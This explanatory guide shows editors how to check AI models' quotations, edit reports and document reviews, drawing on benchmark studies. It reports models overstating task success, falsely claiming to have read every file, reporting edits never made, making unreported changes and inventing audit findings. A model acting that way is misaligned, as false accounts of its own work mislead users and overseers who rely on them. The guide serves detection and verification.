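Some published checks are less strict than their labels suggest. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if it is at least 80% similar to the source passage. Because the check compares the quotation with the entire passage, a perfect 55-character quotation from a 1,000-character passage would score about 10% and count as inaccurate. In *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), the final check covered only the first 120 characters of each piece of a quotation, so errors after that point could pass. The paper acknowledges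 that its verification mark doesn't mean the whole quotation is verbatim.

Programs that check quotations can also miss errors in short pieces. The clinical study's program ignored any piece under ten characters when checking quotations with ellipses. It would skip the "not" in "The tenant may … not … end the lease" and could pass the quotation even if that word were missing from the lease. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires a quotation to be one continuous passage of at least two words and eight characters. This excludes splices, but also legitimate ellipses. The safest option for an editor is to have a person check any quotation that contains a short piece.

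The program is worth testing before an editor relies on it. Rovai and Rovai damaged copies of their material, in one case by altering a single character of a quotation, and confirmed that the relevant check failed each time. An editor can do the same with a quotation or two. Editors who don't program can follow the same steps with a word processor's search box, or have an agent write and run the check. If they use an agent, they should look at the program's output, since the agent's summary is itself a verification claim.

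### Having software print the words

A developer can have the model return only a passage's location and use ordinary software to fetch the text, rather than having the model copy the passage and then checking the copy. Willison (2024), in *7th May 2024*, describes an early version, Matt Yeung's Deterministic Quoting, in which a database lookup supplies the quoted text and the page displays it in a distinct style. The reader can then see which words came directly from the source and which from the model.

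*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a model to cite sentences in a long document by number. Software splits the document into sentences and numbers them. The model writes its answer as a series of statements and follows each with a sentence number or a range, such as 14 or 14–16. The software can then display those sentences next to the statement. Because the software supplies the quotation, the model can't alter its wording, but it can still choose the wrong sentence.

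Anthropic offers developers a similar feature. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the system splits a document into sentences, the model outputs locations in a standard format, and the software converts these into the quoted text. An earlier version of the documentation gave this as the reason Anthropic could guarantee that each citation would point to a real place in the documents. This removes invented quotations from the citations themselves, but the model's own sentences could still contain a made-up phrase in quotation marks.

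The guarantee also depends on the text the software extracted. Scanned PDFs with no readable text can't be cited, and neither can images. For other PDFs, the feature gives page numbers instead of exact character positions. It doesn't guarantee a citation for every statement. Anthropic warns that asking for an answer only in a strict data format may produce few citations or none, and advises developers to check that each item has one.

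Models sometimes give the wrong location. When McCammon asked for the start and end times of passages in a transcript, some answers were off by exactly one sentence. This happened in 12% to 16% of attempts when the request came after a transcript in its original data format, but in only about 5% when the request came first and the transcript gave each sentence before its times. An editor can use a similar method in an ordinary chat by numbering a document's paragraphs and asking for numbers instead of quotations. The editor should then read the paragraph before using it, and check the ones next to it if it doesn't seem to fit.

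Software can also restrict a model as it writes, so that it can only use words from the source document inside a quotation. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) used this method. The resulting quotations are genuine but may not be useful. On biomedical questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 43 out of 100 for citing the right documents and only 17 for choosing the right passages within them.

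Yeginbergen and colleagues also tried letting the model write freely and then replacing each near-quotation with the most similar passage in the source. This worked better for Qwen3-8B, but it could hide an error from an editor. If a lease required 30 days' notice and the model misquoted it as 90, the software would correct the quotation, but the 90-day figure might remain in the model's own sentence.

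A model can quote a document accurately and still choose words that don't support its statement. In *LongCite*, GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement fully, partly or not at all, with half a point for partial support. On a set of realistic questions about long documents, GPT-4o's own answers scored 46.7%, although it cited about six sentences at a time on average across all the tests. A small model trained for the task in the same study scored 62.0% while citing much shorter passages. These models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones that quote almost perfectly.

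### Real quotations that support only part of a claim

The clinical study shows how large the gap can be. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences, using only guideline sections that the researchers had supplied. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then put each sentence through four stages:

1. A language model decided whether the sentence made a clinical claim that needed a source.
2. Software checked whether the claim had a quotation attached.
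3. Software checked whether the quotation was in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses.
4. A model judge decided whether the quotations supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it. It saw only the question, the claim and the quotations.

The table gives the share of each model's claims that passed. The last column also includes claims rescued by a recovery test.

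| Model | Had a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

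Eleven of the 14 models attached verbatim quotations to more than 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0%, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% and partially supported nearly all the others. In one example, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but didn't mention 12 weeks. Of the 401 Opus claims that the quotations didn't fully support, 347 contained an added detail like this, and 40 stated a recommendation more strongly than the quotation did.

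The researchers used the recovery test to find out where those added details came from. For each partly supported claim with an added detail, they gave a language model all the guideline sections that the original model had read. They asked it to copy out a passage that stated the missing part, and software confirmed that the passage was in those sections. For Claude Opus 5, this produced a passage for 316 of 345 claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. Most of its added details therefore seem to have come from guidelines it had read but quoted too little of.

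The 85.1% may be somewhat too high. The software could confirm that a recovered passage was genuine but not that it supported the claim, which is the same weakness the test set out to address. The 37.1% may be slightly too low. Two repeat runs gave 43.4% and 43.2%, and the instructions asked for a "SHORT" quotation, which probably didn't encourage complete ones. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, Opus rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4 to 88.2%. Across all 14 models, the quotations became about 27% longer on average.

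Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences are harder to support fully with a quotation. Of Claude Opus 5's claims with fewer than 25 words, 59.3% had full support, compared with 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so length explains only part of the difference.

The choice of judge also affects which claims count as fully supported. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand and agreed with the main judge, a DeepSeek model, on about 90% of them. Grok 4.3, an alternative judge, was stricter and passed 29.6% of Opus's claims that had a verbatim quotation, compared with 37.8% for the main judge. The large gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 remained under every judge.

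The researchers wrote the questions so that the guidelines would contain the answers, which makes the test easier than many real tasks. When a source doesn't contain the answer, there is nothing to recover. Support is also different from medical correctness, because a guideline may be out of date and a claim with an incomplete quotation may still be true.

A model can quote a source accurately for a claim the source doesn't support. In the *EVis+* study, the tool stated that carbon dioxide levels above 10% reduce the growth of algae. It attached a genuine passage, but the quoted paper reported tests only at 10%. The automated check passed the quotation because the words were real, and a reader noticed the problem. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), a model extracted an acceleration of 65 g as the level at which a satellite test should stop.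 The quoted sentence contained "65 g", so a check of the quotation and its number accepted the value. Only an additional rule about the wording for stopping a test removed it.

A model judge can make the same mistake by treating a passage on the right subject as support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested this by changing legal citations to point to the wrong page of the right case. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of these errors and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the sound citations. Telling it to check the quoted words raised these figures to 51.5% and 5.1%. The same instruction raised the share of errors caught by GPT-5.4 with reasoning from 59.8% to 73.2%, but its false alarms rose from 13.1% to 19.5%. The wrong pages often dealt with the same dispute, so they looked relevant to a model that didn't compare the exact statement with the text.

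An editor can get better evidence by asking the model for short claims and for passages that support every point in them. Once software has confirmed that the quoted words are in the source, the editor should read each claim beside its quotation and look for a number, date, condition or "must" that appears only in the claim. If there is one, the editor should check the surrounding text in the source, where the clinical study found most of the missing details.

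## Checking a model's account of its own edits

Unlike a quotation, which an editor can check against one text, an edit report describes the difference between the old and new versions of a document. An editor who keeps only the new version can't check the report.

Suppose an editor asks a model to move a meeting in an invitation from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. The model may send the right command to another copy, leaving the invitation unchanged. It may change the time but also drop a guest's name, then report only the new time. Or it may report a change it never attempted. The saved file shows what the model did, so the editor can check the report against it. The model's plan and commands are the only places its intent might appear, and the commands can help the editor find out what went wrong.

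### A sentence missing from a Word file

*GPT-5*, a newsletter post from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, contains GPT-5's apology for twice stating that a particular sentence was in a document when it wasn't. The post includes only the model's own account of the failure, not the original exchange, the file or the code, so readers can't check the details. GPT-5 appears to have edited a Word file by writing and running a program, and to have reported success because the program finished without an error.

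The account lists several technical problems, most of them familiar to people who write programs for Word. Word stores a paragraph in pieces called runs and starts a new run wherever the formatting changes. If one word in the middle of a sentence is in italics, the sentence takes up at least three runs, and a program that searches one run at a time won't find it. Curly quotation marks can also make the search fail. If the program is supposed to add a new sentence after one it can't find, it adds nothing. Unless the code handles that case, the program then finishes without reporting an error.

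| Trap | What could happen | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence marking the place is split into runs, or has curly quotation marks | The program adds nothing | Searching the saved file for the new sentence |
| The program counts paragraphs, and the file has an extra empty one | The new sentence lands in the wrong place | Reading the text around it |
| The program writes into a table cell or a header | The sentence is in the file, but not where a reader would look | Opening the file in Word |
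| The program saves under a new name, and the user gets the old file | The model's copy is right and the user's is not | Searching the file that the user received |

Newer models have had similar faults. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that unpacked a Word file, edited its internal code and repacked it, after which Word sometimes rejected the file or silently discarded the change. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which models build software agents, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol confused versions of its program. The model reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

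These examples make the listed faults plausible, but they don't show which one occurred in GPT-5's case. Some of the faults exclude each other, since a program that added nothing can't also have put the sentence in a table cell. GPT-5 could have written the whole list from general knowledge of Word, without looking at the file again. Identifying the actual fault would require examining the program and the saved document.

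The traps also explain only why the sentence was missing, not why GPT-5 said it was there. By its own account, GPT-5 had treated the absence of an error as proof of the change. It proposes a read-back, which means reopening the saved file, searching for the exact sentence and reporting success only if the search finds it. This is good advice whatever went wrong, provided the search covers the file the user will get.

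### Damage elsewhere in the document

A read-back shows whether the new sentence is in the document, but not whether the model damaged anything else. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such damage in 19 models using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark its authors published in April 2026. The benchmark contains 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from 52 professional fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and Python code.

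The benchmark needs no answer key because every task can be reversed. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Then, in a fresh session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference in content is damage from the model's edits.

Software measures the difference by extracting the content of both versions and scoring their similarity. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't. The models went through ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and nobody corrected the document along the way.

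| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one critical failure | Share of the loss due to critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

By the end, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. These percentages come from weighted scores, so a 25% loss doesn't mean a quarter of the words were wrong.

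If the damage built up evenly, a 25% loss over 20 interactions would mean losing about 1.4% each time:

(1 − 0.014)²⁰ ≈ 0.75

The damage was far from even, so that figure might mislead an editor into expecting a slip or two per pass, which ordinary proofreading could catch. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. About half of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs had at least one such failure, which typically lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. An editor who checked a few passes and found near-perfect copies would therefore have learned little about the next one.

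The even rate also understates the early losses. At that rate, the three models would have lost 2.8% after the first round trip, but they lost 4.9% on average.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, which an editor might notice because the document got shorter. The strongest models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it, which an editor might not notice from the length.

The tasks damaged documents more than most editing does. Splitting, merging and sorting a whole document into categories caused more damage than local changes to the text. The files were only a few pages long, but the model also received unrelated documents. Without those, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%. Document length had a larger effect. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Scores also varied widely by field. Of the 19 models,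 17 handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a final score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

In the main test by Laban and colleagues, the models wrote out every changed file in full. The most disputed result is that when four GPT models could also read files, write files and run code, their final scores were about 6 points lower on average. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it out again is the same risky process with an extra step. The models had no dedicated tool for replacing one passage, although they could have done this by running code.

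Willison's objection is a good reason not to conclude that tools don't help. Still, a replacement tool would help more with correcting a sentence than with dividing a ledger into several files. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, posted in May 2026, calls the benchmark a stress test and says that its simple setup doesn't represent finished products, which can reduce the damage with their own checks. A rerun with an exact-match edit tool would settle much of the argument, but nobody seems to have published one.

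### Newer models

The leading models of late 2026 also appear to have no published DELEGATE-52 scores. They would probably do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in 16 months. Two Microsoft Word benchmarks from November 2026 give some idea of what still goes wrong.

Ding and colleagues asked agents to restore the formatting of one object in a real Word document, such as a table or a header. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document, it left everything else intact in 89.6% of cases. In the rest, it changed something the request didn't cover. In some of the failures the researchers found, the document's wording had changed. Opus 4.6 got every required attribute right 60.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for nine people who did the tasks by hand in Word. The people's errors were mostly attributes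 they had overlooked.

In *WordEval* (2026), which covers newer models, Claude Opus 5 failed 83 cases, delivering no document in 24 and a valid but incorrect one in 59. Of those 59, four had a change in the wrong place and one had an unrequested change. Much more often, Opus 5 edited the right object but gave it the wrong setting or structure, such as the wrong style of footnote numbering. Searching the file for the expected words would miss an error like that. Gemini 3.8 Flash delivered no document in 41.7% of cases, which is easy to notice.

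### How often work reports are wrong

These benchmarks score documents, not what the models said about them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the claims in 435 work reports with logs of what the agents had done beforehand. The reports came from real conversations between software developers and coding agents, one from each session. Of the 435, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained more than one.

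The study calls a claim unfaithful if the log contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the log establishes. This is broader than a false verification claim, because a claim that goes too far may still be true. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. The conversations come from SWE-chat, a collection first released in April 2026, so the agents are older than today's leading ones. The developers had chosen to publish their logs and were working on code. The 37% figure is therefore not an estimate for prose editing, for which nobody seems to have done a comparable count.

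To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues categorized 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. A claim could belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | What an equivalent claim would be in document editing |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "All the dates are now in the new format," when two are not |
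| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "I corrected 14 names," when the model corrected ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | "The numbering broke because of the footnotes," with no evidence for the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "The correction is in the final draft," when it is in another copy |

In one case, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The directory listing showed 10. The new files existed and the agent had only miscounted, but the wrong total was also in a status file that later work would rely on.

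In another case, an agent reported that a correction was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project). The pull request had been accepted more than an hour before the agent made the correction, so the accepted version didn't include it. An editor would face the same problem if a model corrected a draft after the designer had taken it for layout.

Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent work. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. These times exclude the pauses before each user message, when the user might have been reading, thinking or testing. The sample contains only errors that somebody noticed. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, although some of the dissatisfaction was probably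 about the broken software and not the agent's report.

Yang and colleagues also built a checker called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each one with the log. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (its precision), and it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall). When they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, its precision was 78.75% and its recall was 59.71%.

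This is a good result for anyone who has the log. However, the detector may share some blind spots with the people who labelled the claims, and it sometimes raised an alarm because the agent hadn't confirmed something that was safe to assume. An editor using an ordinary chat may have no log, but can check a report of changes by comparing the original file with the edited one. This comparison can't verify a claim to have read every page, because reading a file doesn't change it.

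### Edit tools that stop at a mismatch

Editing software can prevent some false reports by raising an error when an edit fails. Anthropic's exact-match text editor tool does this, as does a similar tool in OpenCode, a coding agent. *AT-AT* (2026) reproduces OpenCode's instructions to the model, which say that an edit will fail if the old text is missing, or if it occurs several times and the model hasn't asked to replace every instance. If a misplaced curly apostrophe prevents a match, a tool like this returns an error message, whereas a hastily written program might do nothing.

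*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) attributes most "not found" errors to formatting or small differences in the text. An editor can therefore use the error as a sign that the model's version of the passage may differ from the one in the file.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares ways of telling a tool where to change code. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never changed the wrong place without an error. When the tool accepted the first of several matches instead of stopping, about 2% of edits went wrong silently. Edits that gave only line numbers did much worse. That makes sense, since line 40 still exists after an earlier insertion has moved the intended text to line 41.

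Some edit tools accept inexact matches. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine matching rules in turn, starting with an exact match. A later rule accepts a block if its first and last lines match and the text between them is loosely similar. This may be convenient for code with inconsistent spacing, but it's a poor choice for a contract, where two clauses can begin and end alike.

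Even a strict editing tool shows only that the old text was in the file and that the new text replaced it. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* describes an agent that replaced a passage with an identical one, so the command succeeded but the file did not change. A model can also submit a whole section as the old text and a rewrite of it as the new text, which brings back the risk of changes that nobody asked for.

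*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) illustrates that risk with a scientific manuscript in which one accuracy figure is wrong. A one-line edit and a rewrite of the whole block both correct the figure, but the rewrite also changes "12 layers" to "16 layers" in an unrelated sentence. The rewrite came from a script designed to make this mistake every time, so the example doesn't show how often models make it. Yang also had a model propose edits that each replaced at most 40 lines. The sentence about the layers stayed intact in 94.4% of the edits that the software accepted, so small edits reduce the need for checking but don't remove it.

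### Comparing the report with the diff

A diff shows changes whether or not the model reported them. To make good use of one, an editor can work in this order:

1. Keep a copy of the original where the model can't change it.
2. Ask for a few small edits at a time, and for a report that gives the old and new wording of each.
3. If the product allows it, have the model make the edits with an exact-match tool.
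4. Save the result, then open the file that the model delivered. Search it for each new passage, and check that each passage the model was supposed to remove is gone.
5. Run a diff between the original and the delivered file.
6. Find the entry in the diff for each reported change, then find the report for each entry in the diff.

Suppose a library has this notice:

> The library will close on Friday 12 June for repairs to the roof. Members may return books at the front desk until 5 p.m. Staff expect the work to take about ten days, and the reading room will reopen first.

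The librarian asks a model to move the date to 19 June, shorten the opening of the last sentence, and add "The book drop will stay open" after the second sentence. The model reports that it has made all three changes and delivers this file:

> The library will close on Friday 19 June for repairs to the roof. Members may return books at the front desk until 6 p.m. The work should take about ten days, and the reading room will reopen first.

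| What the model reported | What the diff lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the date to 19 June | "12" became "19" | True |
| Shortened the last sentence | "Staff expect the work to take" became "The work should take" | True |
| Added "The book drop will stay open" | Nothing | False |
| Nothing | "5 p.m." became "6 p.m." | Unreported change |

A read-back exposes the false report because a search for "book drop" finds nothing. It wouldn't expose the new closing time, since nobody had a reason to search for it. A librarian who only checked the items on the model's list would miss it too. The librarian has to check each item on the list against the document, and each change in the document against the list.

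The log might show that the model tried to add the sentence about the book drop and received an error, or that it never tried. The model's report is false either way, but the librarian would respond differently in each case. After an error, the librarian may only need to give the model the exact wording of the neighboring sentence and ask again.

A read-back can also mislead if the passage was in the document before the edit. If another paragraph of the notice had already said the book drop would stay open, the search would have found those words even though the model had added nothing. Searching the original as well, or running the diff, rules this out.

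Diffs have limits too. Some programs compare whole lines, and since a paragraph is often stored as a single line, changing one word marks the whole paragraph as changed. A word-by-word comparison, like the one in the table, is easier to read. If the model has rewritten a chapter, the list of changes may be too long for anyone to check carefully, which is the best practical reason to ask for small edits. A program that extracts only the main text from a Word file may also leave out footnotes, headers and formatting, which Word's own Compare command can include.

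GPT-5's account of its failure also recommends exporting a PDF so that a person can look at the page. This is sensible, but another model shouldn't replace the person. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of documents before and after a change, along with a list of 81 formatting attributes. It identified only 35% of the attributes that had changed.

### Tracked changes and InkSync

Tracked changes show the diff inside the document, where an editor can accept or reject each entry. Their reliability depends on what recorded them. Nutrient's *Introducing Document Authoring AI* describes a system in which the model never edits the document directly. It sends its changes through the editing software, which displays them as tracked changes for a person to review. This is the company's description of its own product, but the design is sound because the software keeps the record.

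If a model creates the Word file and adds the revision marks itself, it may have changed something without marking it. An editor can test for this by rejecting every tracked change in a copy of the file and comparing the result with the original, unedited document. Any difference is a change the model didn't mark.

Researchers were working on this kind of interface well before current models. Laban, Vig and colleagues surveyed 64 professionals for *Beyond the Chat* (2023) and found that 17% sometimes copied a chatbot's entire revised document. Most of the others picked out the changes they wanted by hand, which meant comparing the two drafts themselves.

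Their alternative was InkSync, an editor in which the model had to submit each suggestion as an original passage and its replacement. If the original passage wasn't in the draft word for word, the software discarded the suggestion. Otherwise it underlined the passage, showed which words would be added or removed, and changed the draft only if the writer accepted. Because the writer could see each edit, there was little need for the model to report what it had changed.

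InkSync also warned writers when a suggestion would add new information to the document, and offered search queries for checking it. In a test with marketing emails, this checking step led people to accept 44% fewer inaccurate edits. A separate screen, which traced all the text that came from the model, helped later reviewers identify up to 73% of the inaccurate edits. Those errors were about facts in the world, not about what the model had changed. The warnings depended on the model to label its own suggestions as new information. If it left the label off, the writer saw no warning but could still see the new words and accept or reject them.

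## Having a model review documents and report what it read

When an editor asks a model to review a set of documents instead of editing one, there is no diff to check the report against. The editor has to check separately that the model read the documents and that the problems it lists are in them. A model can find a real problem in one contract without opening the next, or open every contract and list a problem that none of them contains. The editor can check the findings against the documents, but needs a record of the text that reached the model to check what it read.

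### Did the model open the files?

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, to test agents' claims about what they have read. Agents had to complete five review jobs and write a one-page brief for each.

| Job | Files to review | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the settings of a computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
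| Check a collection of mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line products, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The files for every job fit within the context window of every commercial model, so context limits can't explain why those models skipped any. The prompts also asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, so an agent that searched for key terms instead of reading everything could have said so.

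The researchers used the text that the agents' tools returned to measure what the agents had read. Files in a project often share lines, such as a standard heading, so the software looked for lines that occurred in only one file. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result. Seeing the file's name in a folder listing didn't count. The test is lenient, since one line is enough for a file of any length.

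When an agent had left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of those files. It then classified the report by whether it admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed that the agent had read everything.

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

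| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage | Incomplete reviews that left the gap unmentioned | Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
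| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Smyth and colleagues call a review misleading if it falsely claims full coverage or doesn't mention a gap in coverage. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reviews among its incomplete ones, at 59.0%, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 96.2%. Grok-4.6 would look unusually honest if only explicit false claims were counted, but its incomplete reviews usually didn't mention the gap.

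In the paper's most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were harder to fault. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote accurately that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling code doesn't show the model the text, and the text of 85 files never reached it. A Claude Opus 5 run on the proofs produced a much better report, which listed how many it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread proofs in the largest folder the main gap in its review.

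In training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for reporting that it couldn't complete impossible tasks. The three later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. OverclaimBench jobs are possible but tedious, so the earlier training may not carry over to them. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training still rewards models for appearing to finish, but they didn't test this.

These rates come from only five jobs, which the researchers made demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. An editor who gives a model three short letters therefore shouldn't expect it to skip one of them two-thirds of the time. The judge labeled each incomplete review eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases.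 Most disagreements were about whether the model had claimed full coverage or only left the gap unmentioned, so the combined rate of misleading reviews is more dependable than the split between the two.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a much lower rate in ordinary use, with severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. These cases included false claims that a review agent had approved the work. The figure doesn't contradict OverclaimBench, because it counts only severe cases and covers all kinds of coding work. An editor's task of delegating a long, dull review is closer to the OverclaimBench conditions.

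### What the unread files cost

An agent might skip a file because it has correctly judged it unimportant. The planted errors show whether agents got away with it.

| Type of review | Planted errors missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed errors at 1.8 times the rate of reviews that touched every file. Reviews that disclosed a gap missed errors at an even higher rate, but their readers knew that somebody still had to look at the rest. Coverage alone doesn't explain the differences between the rows, because the mix of jobs also differs. For example, disclosed gaps were more common in the proof review, where the errors were harder to spot.

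Smyth and colleagues also recorded whether all the lines needed to identify each error had reached the agent. If they had, the agent reported the error 83.2% of the time. If any were missing, it did so only 1.8% of the time. For an agent that has read the evidence for a fraction *r* of the errors, the expected share it reports is

0.832 × *r* + 0.018 × (1 − *r*)

If the model reads half the evidence, that comes to 42.5%. A more careful model could raise the first number, but it still couldn't find errors in text it hasn't seen.

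Judging by the same figures, touching a file is weak evidence that an agent has read it thoroughly. Reviews that touched every file missed 32.4% of the errors, about twice the 16.8% that agents missed when they had read all the evidence. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

A model may read a faulty passage and describe a correct one. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change. In those runs it also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. A reviewer who asks for the exact wording of each step and searches the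 file for it would catch the substitution.

### Sharing the work among subagents

Some agents can start subagents, which are separate model sessions that do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether using subagents helps, with three Claude models and three GPT models in 1,200 further runs. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

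| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted errors reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row follows from the two above it. As the researchers emphasize, subagents didn't make incomplete reviews more honest. But an editor who doesn't know whether a review is complete cares more about the last row, where subagents helped considerably. When Claude Opus 5 had to use them, it left only six of its 100 reviews incomplete and reported 95.7% of the planted errors, up from 69.7%.

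Subagents add another unchecked report. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 may pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. If a subagent skips a file and reports that it finished, the main agent may unintentionally repeat the false claim. A record of the main agent's actions won't reveal the error unless it includes which files the subagents opened.

### Findings that aren't in the documents

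In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested the other claim in a review, that the reported problems are in the documents. They planted three errors in each of 150 published papers on medicine and supply chains. One was a misspelling, one reversed a claim's meaning (such as by changing "robust" to "fragile"), and one inserted an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

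| Job | Papers | Errors found | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 | 2.8% | 1% to 7% |

In the large batches, the model filled its reports with errors nobody had planted, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". Neither phrase appears in any of the papers. The model gave page numbers, original wording and reasons for these invented errors, in the table format the researchers had requested. These reports had the same layout as the ones with genuine findings.

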